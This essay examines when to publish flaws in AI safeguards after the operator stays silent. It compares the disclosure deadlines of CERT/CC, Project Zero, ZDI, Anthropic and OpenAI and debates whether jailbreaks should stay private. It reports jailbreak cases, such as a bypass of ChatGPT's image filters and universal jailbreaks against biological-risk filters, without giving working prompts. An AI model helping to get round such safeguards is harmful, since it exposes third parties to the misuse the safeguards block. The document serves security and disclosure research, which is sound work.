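# Publication deadlines when the operators of AI safeguards do not respond

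## What a safeguard flaw is, and what happens after it is reported

Companies that offer AI systems to the public add safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent or detect harmful use. Academics, security firms and hobbyists regularly find safeguards that do not work. The custom, which comes from software security, is for the finder to tell the company privately and wait to publish until the company has had time to fix the flaw. If the company does not respond, the finder has to decide when to publish, how much to reveal, and whether to involve anyone else.

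In May 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported to OpenAI that it had got ChatGPT to produce graphic violent images that the image filters should have stopped. OpenAI had apparently still not replied when Mindgard published an account on June 22, according to the security company Malwarebytes, although OpenAI did respond when the BBC asked about the story. Malwarebytes chose not to link to Mindgard's post, partly because the images were disturbing even in redacted form and partly because the report had apparently gone unanswered. In July Axios reported that the same technique worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). SpaceXAI did not answer a request for comment.

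None of this shows what OpenAI was doing between May and June. For someone in Mindgard's position, silence means getting no substantive reply, whether that means no answer at all, an automatic receipt, or an acknowledgement with no follow-up. The person who reported the flaw can't tell whether the company has lost the report or is halfway through a repair.

### Three kinds of safeguard

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out of it. If someone asks an image generator for a nude picture of a classmate, the filter may block the request, or let the model draw the picture and then withhold it. The classmate depends on this filter most, and may never have used the image generator.

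A detector classifies material that may have come from anywhere. A teacher pastes an essay into a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote it, a mail service checks each incoming message for spam, and a social network scans posts for harassment. Both the teacher and the student rely on the essay detector, and the student bears the consequences if it is wrong.

Developers train the chatbot model itself, rather than a separate program, to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on poisoning someone. Parents rely on these refusals when a child uses a chatbot for homework, and anyone a malicious user might want to hurt relies on them without knowing it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

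The operator of a safeguard is the company, team or maintainer that runs it and could change it. Operators often use several kinds of safeguard together. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a language model that can write hate speech and runs alongside a hate speech detector. The developer would list hate speech as a possible output in the model's documentation, but state in the whole system's documentation that the detector blocks it. If hate speech reaches the user, it is therefore a failure of the system, even though it is a known limitation of the model. The same questions arise for protective image tools, which artists apply to their pictures before posting them so that AI models learn less from them.

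### Why researchers speak of flaws

Security researchers have long called the problems they report vulnerabilities. The best-known catalog of vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), is managed by the US nonprofit MITRE. It defines a vulnerability as a problem in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many safeguard failures don't fit this definition well. For example, when a chatbot writes a convincing threatening letter on request, no data leaks, no files are corrupted, and the chatbot stays online.

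Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed the wider term "flaw", which covers any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope set out by the developer. Intent is the model's stated purpose, and scope is the boundary of its intended operation, including the limitations its developer has acknowledged. Both should appear in the model card, the developer's description of what the model is for and how well it performs.

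A second definition has a longer history. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, described a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, which presents an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, define "flaw" in nearly the same words, but the policy can concern safety, security or other undesirable effects. They use "incident" only for a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers tend to call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security professionals tend to call them a "vulnerability".

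The two definitions of a flaw can give different answers about the same behavior. SpaceXAI warns in Grok's terms of service that output may be sexual or violent depending on the prompt. The company could argue that sexual or violent images are therefore within the declared scope and are not flaws under Cattell and colleagues' definition. Longpre and colleagues' definition also covers implicit policies, which makes that argument harder to defend but allows more dispute about what the implicit policy was.

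Even with an agreed definition, a flaw in an AI system is harder to establish than an ordinary software bug, because everyone expects such systems to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter as an example. A report that one unwanted message got through is of little use, and thousands of such messages may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report describing an easily repeated way around the filter is more useful. Some outputs, however, are so unacceptable to the developer that a single one is enough to establish a flaw. Between these extremes, the finder has to show that the failures exceed the normal error rate, and the operator may disagree in good faith.

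The failure is also hard to reproduce. Most consumer models run on the operator's servers, where the operator can change them at any time without a visible version number. After a repair, outsiders cannot repeat the original test. Results vary from one attempt to the next, too. When Axios tried Mindgard's technique on Grok, the chatbot repeatedly refused, although Mindgard had supplied a video of the technique working the previous weekend.

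The software catalogs have treated such cases inconsistently. Cattell and colleagues recount that a weakness in a machine-learning system at the email-security company Proofpoint received a CVE number. A weakness in a malware detector from another company, Cylance, led to a public note from a coordination center but no CVE number.

A flaw in a safeguard is a condition that lets someone defeat the safeguard's stated purpose or makes it give wrong results. For example, an essay detector that keeps flagging honest students' work is flawed even if it catches every cheat.

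### From report to publication

AI researchers have borrowed a process called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees with the operator when to publish it. The period of secrecy is called an embargo. Much of the standard advice comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. It acts as a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to operators and can publish them itself. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, repair, public awareness, and installation of the fix. The finder has five things to do or wait for, and communication can stop at any of them.

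The finder first has to get a report to the right place. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and that many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know these channels existed. A report can also reach one company and miss others with the same flaw, because recipients do not by default pass reports on to competitors. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI partly to let a finder send one report to many developers and coordinators at once. If a report reaches CERT/CC this way, its experts and a sister team for AI incidents review it and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

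Next, the operator should acknowledge the report. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies suggest a limit of two to three business days in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They also advise companies to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue them.

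In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent OpenAI 20 separate reports of harmful ChatGPT responses through the company's European reporting form. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, one reply arrived within two weeks, and it neither identified the report it concerned nor addressed the problem. The test gives some idea of what can happen when a finder reports a flaw through a general-purpose form. It is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats a researcher who writes to its security team, because the reports were a user's complaints about content.

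The operator then triages the report, checking whether it is accurate and deciding how urgent it is. Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure for AI in which the operator first checks whether the sample inputs and outputs support the claim, then whether the behavior violates the model's stated intent and falls within its scope. The operator may reject the report at either point, or object that the samples are statistically unrepresentative. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential company data without passing it on.

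Without such a panel, a report that falls outside an operator's program may stall. In *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC advises that a company able to fix an out-of-scope problem should handle it as if it were in scope. An open refusal is in one respect easier on the finder than silence, because once a company has reviewed a report and said it will do nothing, CERT/CC considers the finder's obligation to the process effectively over, and the finder may publish or turn to a coordinator.

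A software company usually fixes a flaw by correcting some code, whereas the operator of an AI model may have to retrain it, alter its architecture or redefine what it is for. An operator may therefore be working on a fix during weeks without news. Finders can misread this silence, as happened with ordinary software in 2015, when Ammar Askar published a flaw in the game Minecraft after its maker, Mojang, had ignored two requests for a status update. He had concluded that Mojang had not attempted a repair. Mojang had attempted one but had not tested it against the demonstration he had supplied, and the flaw remained. One more exchange of messages might have revealed that the fix had failed. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* reproduces Askar's later admission that a final warning would probably have been in order.

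The last step is publication. The finder, the operator and any coordinator may each issue an advisory, and CERT/CC publishes after 45 days by default. Customers who use ordinary software have little reason to install a patch if they don't know about the flaw. The operator of a hosted AI model makes the change on its own servers and users need do nothing, so it can repair a safeguard without telling anyone. CISA and its partners urge companies not to make such silent fixes. A finder who has heard nothing may therefore discover that the flaw is gone and be unable to tell whether the report led to the fix.

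CERT/CC considers a company that had been in contact non-responsive if it has not replied for at least two weeks despite repeated attempts to reach it. An agreed embargo date must also have passed or, if the parties set no date, six weeks must have gone by since the company's last response. Even then, CERT/CC advises the finder to send the company a copy of the planned publication a few days ahead. Mindgard published somewhere between three and seven and a half weeks after reporting to OpenAI.

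### Publishing or waiting

Publishing a flaw may let harmful users do something they could not do before, which is called misuse uplift. But while it stays unpublished, others go on trusting a safeguard that does not work, and the damage they suffer as a result is called reliance harm. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of vulnerabilities can favor attackers when the people running the affected systems have no means of fixing them. Elsewhere, CERT/CC advises that once coordination has plainly failed, early publication may make more sense than withholding information from people who could use it to defend themselves.

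How well people can protect themselves when an AI safeguard fails varies widely. A teacher who learns that an essay detector misfires can stop using it immediately, but someone whose photographs are online can do very little about a stranger using an image generator with a broken filter, and has to wait for the operator to fix it. Keeping a flaw secret does not guarantee protection either, because someone else may find it independently, which is called rediscovery. CISA and its partners cite this as a reason why long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. The finder has to estimate all of this without the most useful evidence, the operator's records of who uses the system and how.

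Finders and the people who advise them have four main options. They can set a deadline, a date on which the finder will publish whether or not a fix exists, and keep to it even if the operator does not respond. They can keep a working bypass private until the operator has fixed it, however long that takes. Before a fix is ready, they can warn people who depend on a broken tool. Or they can let an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC decide when to publish and in how much detail.

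## The case for a deadline that runs despite silence

Many teams that look for flaws in other people's software name a publication date in their first report. Google's Project Zero, which has done this work since 2014, used the same line for years: "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." If the vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the software) released a fix in time, Project Zero would publish the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it would publish them on day 90. Project Zero (2019, later updated) explained the practice in an FAQ.

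If the publication date is fixed in advance, the finder does not need to work out why a vendor has gone quiet, because the date holds whatever the reason. A vendor that wants more time has to ask for it. Project Zero used to allow 14 extra days, but only to a vendor that committed to releasing a fix within them. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the AI company Anthropic's policy on flaws that it and its Claude models find in others' software, lets the company grant the same extension to a vendor that is making progress. A vendor that never replies gets no extra time from either.

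### Why finders stopped letting vendors choose the date

Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors decide when flaws could be published. The reasoning had been that publishing before a fix needlessly exposes users to attack. According to Project Zero, many fixes took over six months under that arrangement, and some flaws were never fixed.

That reasoning works only if nobody else knows about the flaw. Project Zero argued that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, although it admitted it could not be sure whether an attacker had already found any particular one.

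In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) of Google's security team reported that vendors were increasingly using "responsible disclosure", then the usual name for private reporting, as a reason to put off repairs indefinitely. They also disliked the name because it made researchers who published without the vendor's consent look irresponsible. In their view, leaving a serious flaw open for years could be the irresponsible choice.

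They proposed an upper limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Two months later they added that they did not intend the limit to punish unresponsive vendors. They had asked how long users should go without knowing about a critical flaw, since a user who knows can disable a service, restrict access to it or press the vendor for information. A deadline can therefore warn users as well as pressure the vendor, and the warning still helps anyone who can switch the software off when the vendor has gone out of business.

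Supporters also value a fixed date because it treats every vendor alike. This matters particularly for Google, which competes with many of the companies whose software it examines. The security writer Bruce Schneier, discussing a later change to the rules, pointed out that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). A uniform deadline at least prevents Google from giving rivals less time than other vendors, though Google still chooses which products to examine. By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline for only 10 of Project Zero's 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which it kept private for 216 days.

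### From immediate publication to 90 days

In 2000 many researchers believed in full disclosure, which meant giving all the details to everybody at once. The security company SecurityFocus often posted working attack code while it was still trying to reach the vendor. Its chief technology officer, Elias Levy, defended this in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*, arguing that most vendors would dismiss a flaw as theoretical until somebody wrote a program that exploited it. Many people thought that CERT/CC, by contrast, told only vendors about flaws.

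*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from October 9, 2000, CERT/CC would publish the vulnerabilities reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC continued to withhold attack code because it judged that such code harmed far more people than it helped. Allan Paller, research director at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also thought that CERT/CC would be criticized whatever it did.

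CERT/CC still uses a 45-day deadline. It explains in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that this can already be tough for a large organization to meet, and that a shorter deadline would not realistically help. Some people would rather keep a flaw quiet until a fix exists, but CERT/CC answers that finders often publish flaws themselves to pressure the vendor when no responsible body will do it. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system.

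Commercial finders started with much longer limits. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors. When it introduced a six-month deadline, about 120 of its reported flaws were still waiting for a fix, and some were three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. ZDI later cut the limit to 120 days, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*.

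Project Zero settled on a 90-day deadline, and Google changed its general policy from 60 days to 90 in February 2015. In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw much earlier. It hoped vendors would hurry so that their users would have the rest of the 90 days to install the patch. Willis (2021), writing for the team, reported that vendors had not become significantly faster and still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore moved to a rule it called 90+30, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users 30 more to install it.

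Willis called the new rule a slight regression for defenders who use the technical details, and expected to shorten its deadlines soon. He suggested 84 and 28 days for 2022, because a deadline set in multiples of seven days is less likely to fall on a weekend. The reduction never came, and the 90+30 rule stayed in force until November 2026.

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of sending a report, which vendor had received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. The notices contained no technical details. Willis explained that they were mainly for companies that build another firm's component into their own products, such as a phone maker that uses a chip company's driver, so that these companies could watch for fixes they would need to pass on. Schneier liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that an announcement with no indication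 of severity could cause needless panic. Willis accepted that vendors that don't supply such companies might find the attention unwelcome, but by then they accounted for only a minority of the vulnerabilities Project Zero reported.

### The November 2026 changes

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a policy it calls "Full X", under which it publishes a flaw X days after reporting it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets X at 90 immediately, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028.

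Project Zero's publication date no longer depends on when the vendor releases a fix. The team has dropped the 30 days for installing patches, which it called soak time, and the 14-day grace period. It will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws and say so if they have not, but it no longer has to find out before publishing.

Project Zero's *90+30 policy* illustrates the effect with a vendor that releases a patch 47 days after receiving the report. Under the old rule, the details came out on day 77. Under Full 90, they come out later, on day 90. Under Full 60, users have 13 days to install the patch before the details are published, and under Full 30, the details are published 17 days before the patch is released.

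Silvanovich's main reason is that language models have made attackers faster at finding and exploiting flaws, and made it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also use a model to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. She therefore thinks the 30 days of soak time no longer protected users and could give them a false sense of secrecy. This is her answer to the complaint that ended the 2020 experiment. She describes instant exploitation after a patch as a reasonable but imperfect approximation of what attackers do, so some users who are slow to update may still lose protection.

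Her other reason is workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It often had to write to a vendor several times to agree whether a flaw was fixed, and this was becoming unmanageable. Both sides can automate a rule with only one date.

A few exceptions remain. Google's separate seven-day deadline applies to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks. It may also grant rare extensions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

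Three days later, Anthropic announced its own changes in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports it sends on or after January 1, 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days instead of 45 before it publishes full technical details, a kind of waiting period that Project Zero has just abolished. Anthropic's seven-day target for flaws under active attack stays the same.

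Anthropic has also cut the time it waits for a reply from 30 days to 15. If a maintainer, the person or group in charge of a software project, has not answered the first report by then, Anthropic will aim to take the matter to an outside coordinator. This does not extend the deadline, and Anthropic intends to publish when the original period expires.

The company's reasons resemble Silvanovich's. Earlier policies assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that two finders were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common, though it published no figures on this with the announcement. An observation by Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, gives this claim some support. He had noticed in April that independent finders were sending duplicate reports of the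 same issue. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quoted Lang's observation during a debate among maintainers.

Anthropic's dates are targets, and it leaves itself more room than Project Zero does. It will work out a separate timetable with the vendor when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to an internet standard. The new limits do not cover flaws that an AI system found and no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

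Anthropic had also not kept to its existing deadline. When it made the announcement, it still hadn't published reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that it had sent to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, and it gave them 30 more days. A deadline prevents a silent vendor from blocking publication only if the finder publishes when the deadline arrives.

### Whether serious flaws should come out sooner

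Project Zero gives vendors the same number of days to fix every flaw, whereas Anthropic gives them less time for more serious ones. Silvanovich argues for a single deadline on the grounds that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably leave a minor bug for later, but attackers can still find it in the meantime.

Anthropic gave no reason for its two tiers. The obvious one is that users lose more for each day a serious flaw stays open, but they also lose more if publication leads attackers to it before a fix exists, so severity alone does not settle whether to publish earlier. Severity matters more for how a maintainer should divide limited time. If ten reports arrive at once, shorter deadlines for the dangerous flaws encourage the maintainer to deal with those first.

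The two organizations disagree partly because they report different kinds of flaws. Project Zero publishes only serious flaws in its tracker, so it has less need to sort them. Anthropic also reports lesser flaws, and asks maintainers to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a large batch.

When a maintainer and Anthropic disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's assessment, so a maintainer who considers the flaw minor could gain 15 days by saying so. If the maintainer says nothing, Anthropic has only its own rating to rely on.

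### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Before announcing Full X, Project Zero asked the vendors to which it reports the most flaws for comments. They worried most that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the vendors were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that staff might work on Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by spreading the reductions over nearly 14 months. Anthropic is making its whole reduction in one step, about six weeks after announcing it.

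The first of those worries is also the oldest objection to deadlines. In its earlier answers, Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws had a neutral short-term effect on what attackers could do. A typical report described only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another flaw. That defense is weaker now that language models help attackers exploit flaws faster. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in delaying publication, which is partly why she did not go straight to 30 days.

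Maintainers of free software disagree among themselves. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley described a seemingly endless flood of reports from researchers using language models in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found this way, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle later wrote there that other maintainers facing similar floods, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. These maintainers were questioning secrecy that exists partly for their own benefit.

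Lucas Holt (2026), who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, answered that this might suit large projects but not small ones. He wrote that somebody else could find the same flaw in an obscure program, but that did not mean anybody was looking. He added that a hobbyist with a day job cannot repair a flaw during working hours, and that even a fix written with AI needs testing before release. Stanley accepted these points and said he was speaking as a coordinator for large projects, which already limited embargoes to 90 days and whose procedures were "bursting at the seams".

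Holt was objecting to publication with no notice. He asked for "a few" days and did not expect 90. He also wanted anyone who intended to go public to propose a patch. A 30-day limit easily meets the first request, and Anthropic includes a patch with its reports where it can. His point about obscure programs is harder to answer, because rediscovery is the main reason for the shorter deadlines and is probably much less likely for a program that few people examine.

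### What other finders do when a vendor never replies

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) has a separate procedure for vendors that do not respond. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, ZDI tries again if a vendor has not acknowledged the first message within five business days. After another five business days, it may ask an intermediary to make contact. ZDI's *Frequently asked questions* mentions industry partners and national response teams as possible intermediaries. If every reasonable attempt has failed, ZDI may publish an advisory 15 business days after the first message. A vendor that replies in time gets 120 days to fix the flaw.

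If those 120 days pass without a fix or a reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that explains how users can protect themselves. It also plans to publish a summary of its exchanges with vendors that do not patch a flaw. It refuses to let a flaw be "kept quiet" just because a vendor does not want to deal with it.

The security firm VulnCheck gives every vendor 120 days, with no extensions, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026. If the vendor has issued neither a patch nor an advisory by then, VulnCheck publishes its own advisory. The 120 days may end early if a vendor says it will issue neither. Project Zero's earlier answers described a similar practice. When a vendor declined to fix a flaw, the team made the report public and added an assessment of the vendor's response.

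VulnCheck's policy gives vendors an odd incentive to stay silent, because a vendor that openly refuses may lose its remaining time, while one that ignores the report can keep all 120 days. Under ZDI's procedure, a vendor has to answer to get the 120 days. A finder who wants replies therefore has good reason to prefer ZDI's procedure, provided the messages are reaching someone. CERT/CC notes that vendors whose contacts cannot be found often become easier to reach after someone publishes a flaw or two without their involvement.

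OpenAI decided against fixed dates. Its June 2025 announcement, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, described open-ended timelines as friendly to developers. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Seventeen months later, Anthropic also started from AI's growing ability to find flaws, but concluded that vendors should have less time. The two companies were responding to different problems that can occur together, since a complicated flaw can take longer to repair and still be easy for someone else's model to find.

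Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI may make a flaw public without the vendor's consent if the vendor is unreachable or unresponsive, or has not acted with appropriate diligence. It may also report the flaw to a body such as CISA. But OpenAI has to judge when a vendor has been silent for too long, and the vendor cannot know in advance when that will be. With a fixed deadline, both would know the date from the start.

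### One report under different rules

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on February 3, 2027, the day after Project Zero's limit falls to 60 days. The vendor never answers, and there is no sign that attackers are using the flaw. The table shows what would happen under each organization's policy. CERT/CC's date assumes that it received the report on the same day, and ZDI's date doesn't account for public holidays.

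| Date in 2027 | Time since the report | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 18 | 15 days | Anthropic aims to involve a coordinator |
| February 24 | 15 business days | ZDI may publish an advisory |
| March 5 | 30 days | Anthropic publishes |
| March 20 | 45 days | CERT/CC publishes |
| April 4 | 60 days | Project Zero publishes under Full 60 |
| June 3 | 120 days | VulnCheck publishes |

The longest wait is four times as long as Anthropic's for the same flaw and the same lack of response. OpenAI is not in the table because its policy sets no date.

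Anthropic's coordinator would have only 15 days, from February 18 to March 5, to find someone at the vendor and get them to act. If the coordinator were CERT/CC and it counted its usual 45 days from the day Anthropic got in touch, it would not publish until April 4. Unless the two agreed on a date, Anthropic would publish a month before the organization it had asked for help. A coordinator brought in so late in a 30-day period may be able to warn the vendor, but the vendor would have little time to make a repair.

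### Rules written for software

None of these policies mentions jailbreaks. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to open-source software, and to closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. A different policy covers outside researchers who report problems to Anthropic, so the 30-day rule does not set how long someone who has found a jailbreak of Claude should wait before publishing. OpenAI's outbound policy likewise concerns flaws in third-party software. The CERT/CC, Project Zero and VulnCheck policies are written for vulnerabilities and patches. ZDI's policy extends to services and to corrective measures other than patches, but it is also written for conventional security flaws.

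A finder could still use a deadline from one of them, and Full X would suit AI safeguards well in one respect. Silvanovich observes that it is especially hard to agree on whether a flaw is fixed when the code runs where the public cannot see it, as it does for most commercial chatbots. A finder who publishes on a set date does not have to settle that question first. The waiting period after a patch would have little purpose, because the operator of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once.

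The length of the deadline is harder to transfer to AI safeguards. Project Zero chose 90 days, and then 60 and 30, with software repairs in mind, but an operator may have to retrain a model to remove a jailbreak. The closest equivalents in software are flaws that require a change to a standard or are unusually hard to fix. CERT/CC allows more time for changes to standards. For unusually hard fixes, Anthropic negotiates a timetable with the vendor, which it cannot do if the vendor does not respond. Publishing a jailbreak may also be riskier than publishing a software flaw. Project Zero could once argue that an attacker needed considerable skill to turn one of its reports into a working attack, whereas an attacker can use some jailbreaks just by copying them into a chat window.

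## The case for keeping a bypass private until it is fixed

Some jailbreaks work for anyone who can copy and paste, so a person who finds one may decide to set no publication date and wait for the operator's fix. The case for waiting is strongest when a safeguard keeps the public from getting help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Anthropic, for example, wants the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, to block work on ransomware, self-spreading malware and the sabotage of power and water supplies.

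Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) oppose permanent secrecy, but they agree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the operator blocks it. They cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks himself.

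OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks on biological topics requires a single prompt that gets a model to answer all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Anyone who got hold of a winning prompt could use it without further engineering.

Publication also does little for the people at risk. Unlike the users of a flawed program, the victims of a biological attack have nothing to disable or patch, and they may never have used the chatbot. Only the operator can repair the filter, and the finder has already told the operator about the bypass.

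Fixing a bypass stops the model from giving out more harmful instructions, but anyone who obtained them earlier still has them. The same method may also work on several companies' models, so a finder who publishes as soon as the first company has fixed it exposes the others. Anyone who follows this argument consistently has to wait until every affected company has fixed it.

Anthropic has relied to some extent on jailbreaks staying private. In a May 2025 report on its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, the company judged it unlikely that an attacker would obtain a highly effective universal jailbreak that somebody else had found but not published. That judgment would not apply to a published jailbreak, which anyone could look up.

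### Why publishing AI research may favor attackers

The theoretical argument for caution is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Critics answered with arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month.

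Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that both sides borrowed ideas from a field where publication is unusually safe. They proposed weighing what attackers gain from publication against what defenders gain. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the information anyway or cannot use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range of ability the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made attack code extends this range to people with very little skill.

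Defenders gain from publication only if they did not already know about the problem, a good fix exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. New software flaws also keep appearing, so attackers are likely to find some on their own.

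Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble this case more often than a software flaw, because it tends to exploit social habits. They described criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no company can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice.

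They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count the wider benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that people could misuse, such as a better text generator, so applying their argument to jailbreaks takes a further step. A jailbreak is a flaw in a particular product, which the operator can change, much as a software company can. The flaw may be easy to patch, but the harm it lets through may be hard to remedy, as with a pathogen for which no vaccine exists.

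### Which premises hold in 2026

Evidence is mixed on how hard it is to find a jailbreak independently. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to defeat a new set of filters. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies and ran this one, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and only one team passed every level with a fully universal jailbreak. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

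A finder who has beaten a well-defended model may know something that few attackers could work out. Keeping a bypass secret protects much less when the model is weakly defended. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against deciding whether to publish by considering only the most capable attackers. A government laboratory might find the jailbreak anyway, but many more people have less skill and computing power and might not. They also reject the argument that a finder may publish because somebody else soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

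The premise that AI misuse is hard to fix holds for some jailbreaks but not all. After a reported jailbreak contributed to the US government's suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks could exploit a fundamental capability of the model and take a long time to patch.

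The premise about how far a fix spreads has weakened the most over time. Shevlane and Dafoe gave a website as an example of a system where one central change protects everybody, and a hosted chatbot works the same way. But a fix at OpenAI still doesn't protect Google's users, and a developer can't recall models that people have already downloaded. One more jailbreak matters less for downloaded models, however, because someone who has the model on their own computer has other ways to remove its refusals.

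The case for withholding a jailbreak now depends mainly on how easily people can copy it and how severe and permanent the harm could be. The difficulty of fixing it is a weaker reason to withhold than it was in 2020. If the operator of a hosted model acts promptly, the finder may not have to wait long for a fix.

### Confidentiality terms in practice

OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, but the company handles some of them in private programs. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Under the terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), published that April, "[a]ll prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

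In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* introduced a comparable bounty for finding universal jailbreaks in filters the company had not yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its terms, which bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without Anthropic's "express consent". They describe both companies' restrictions as indefinite.

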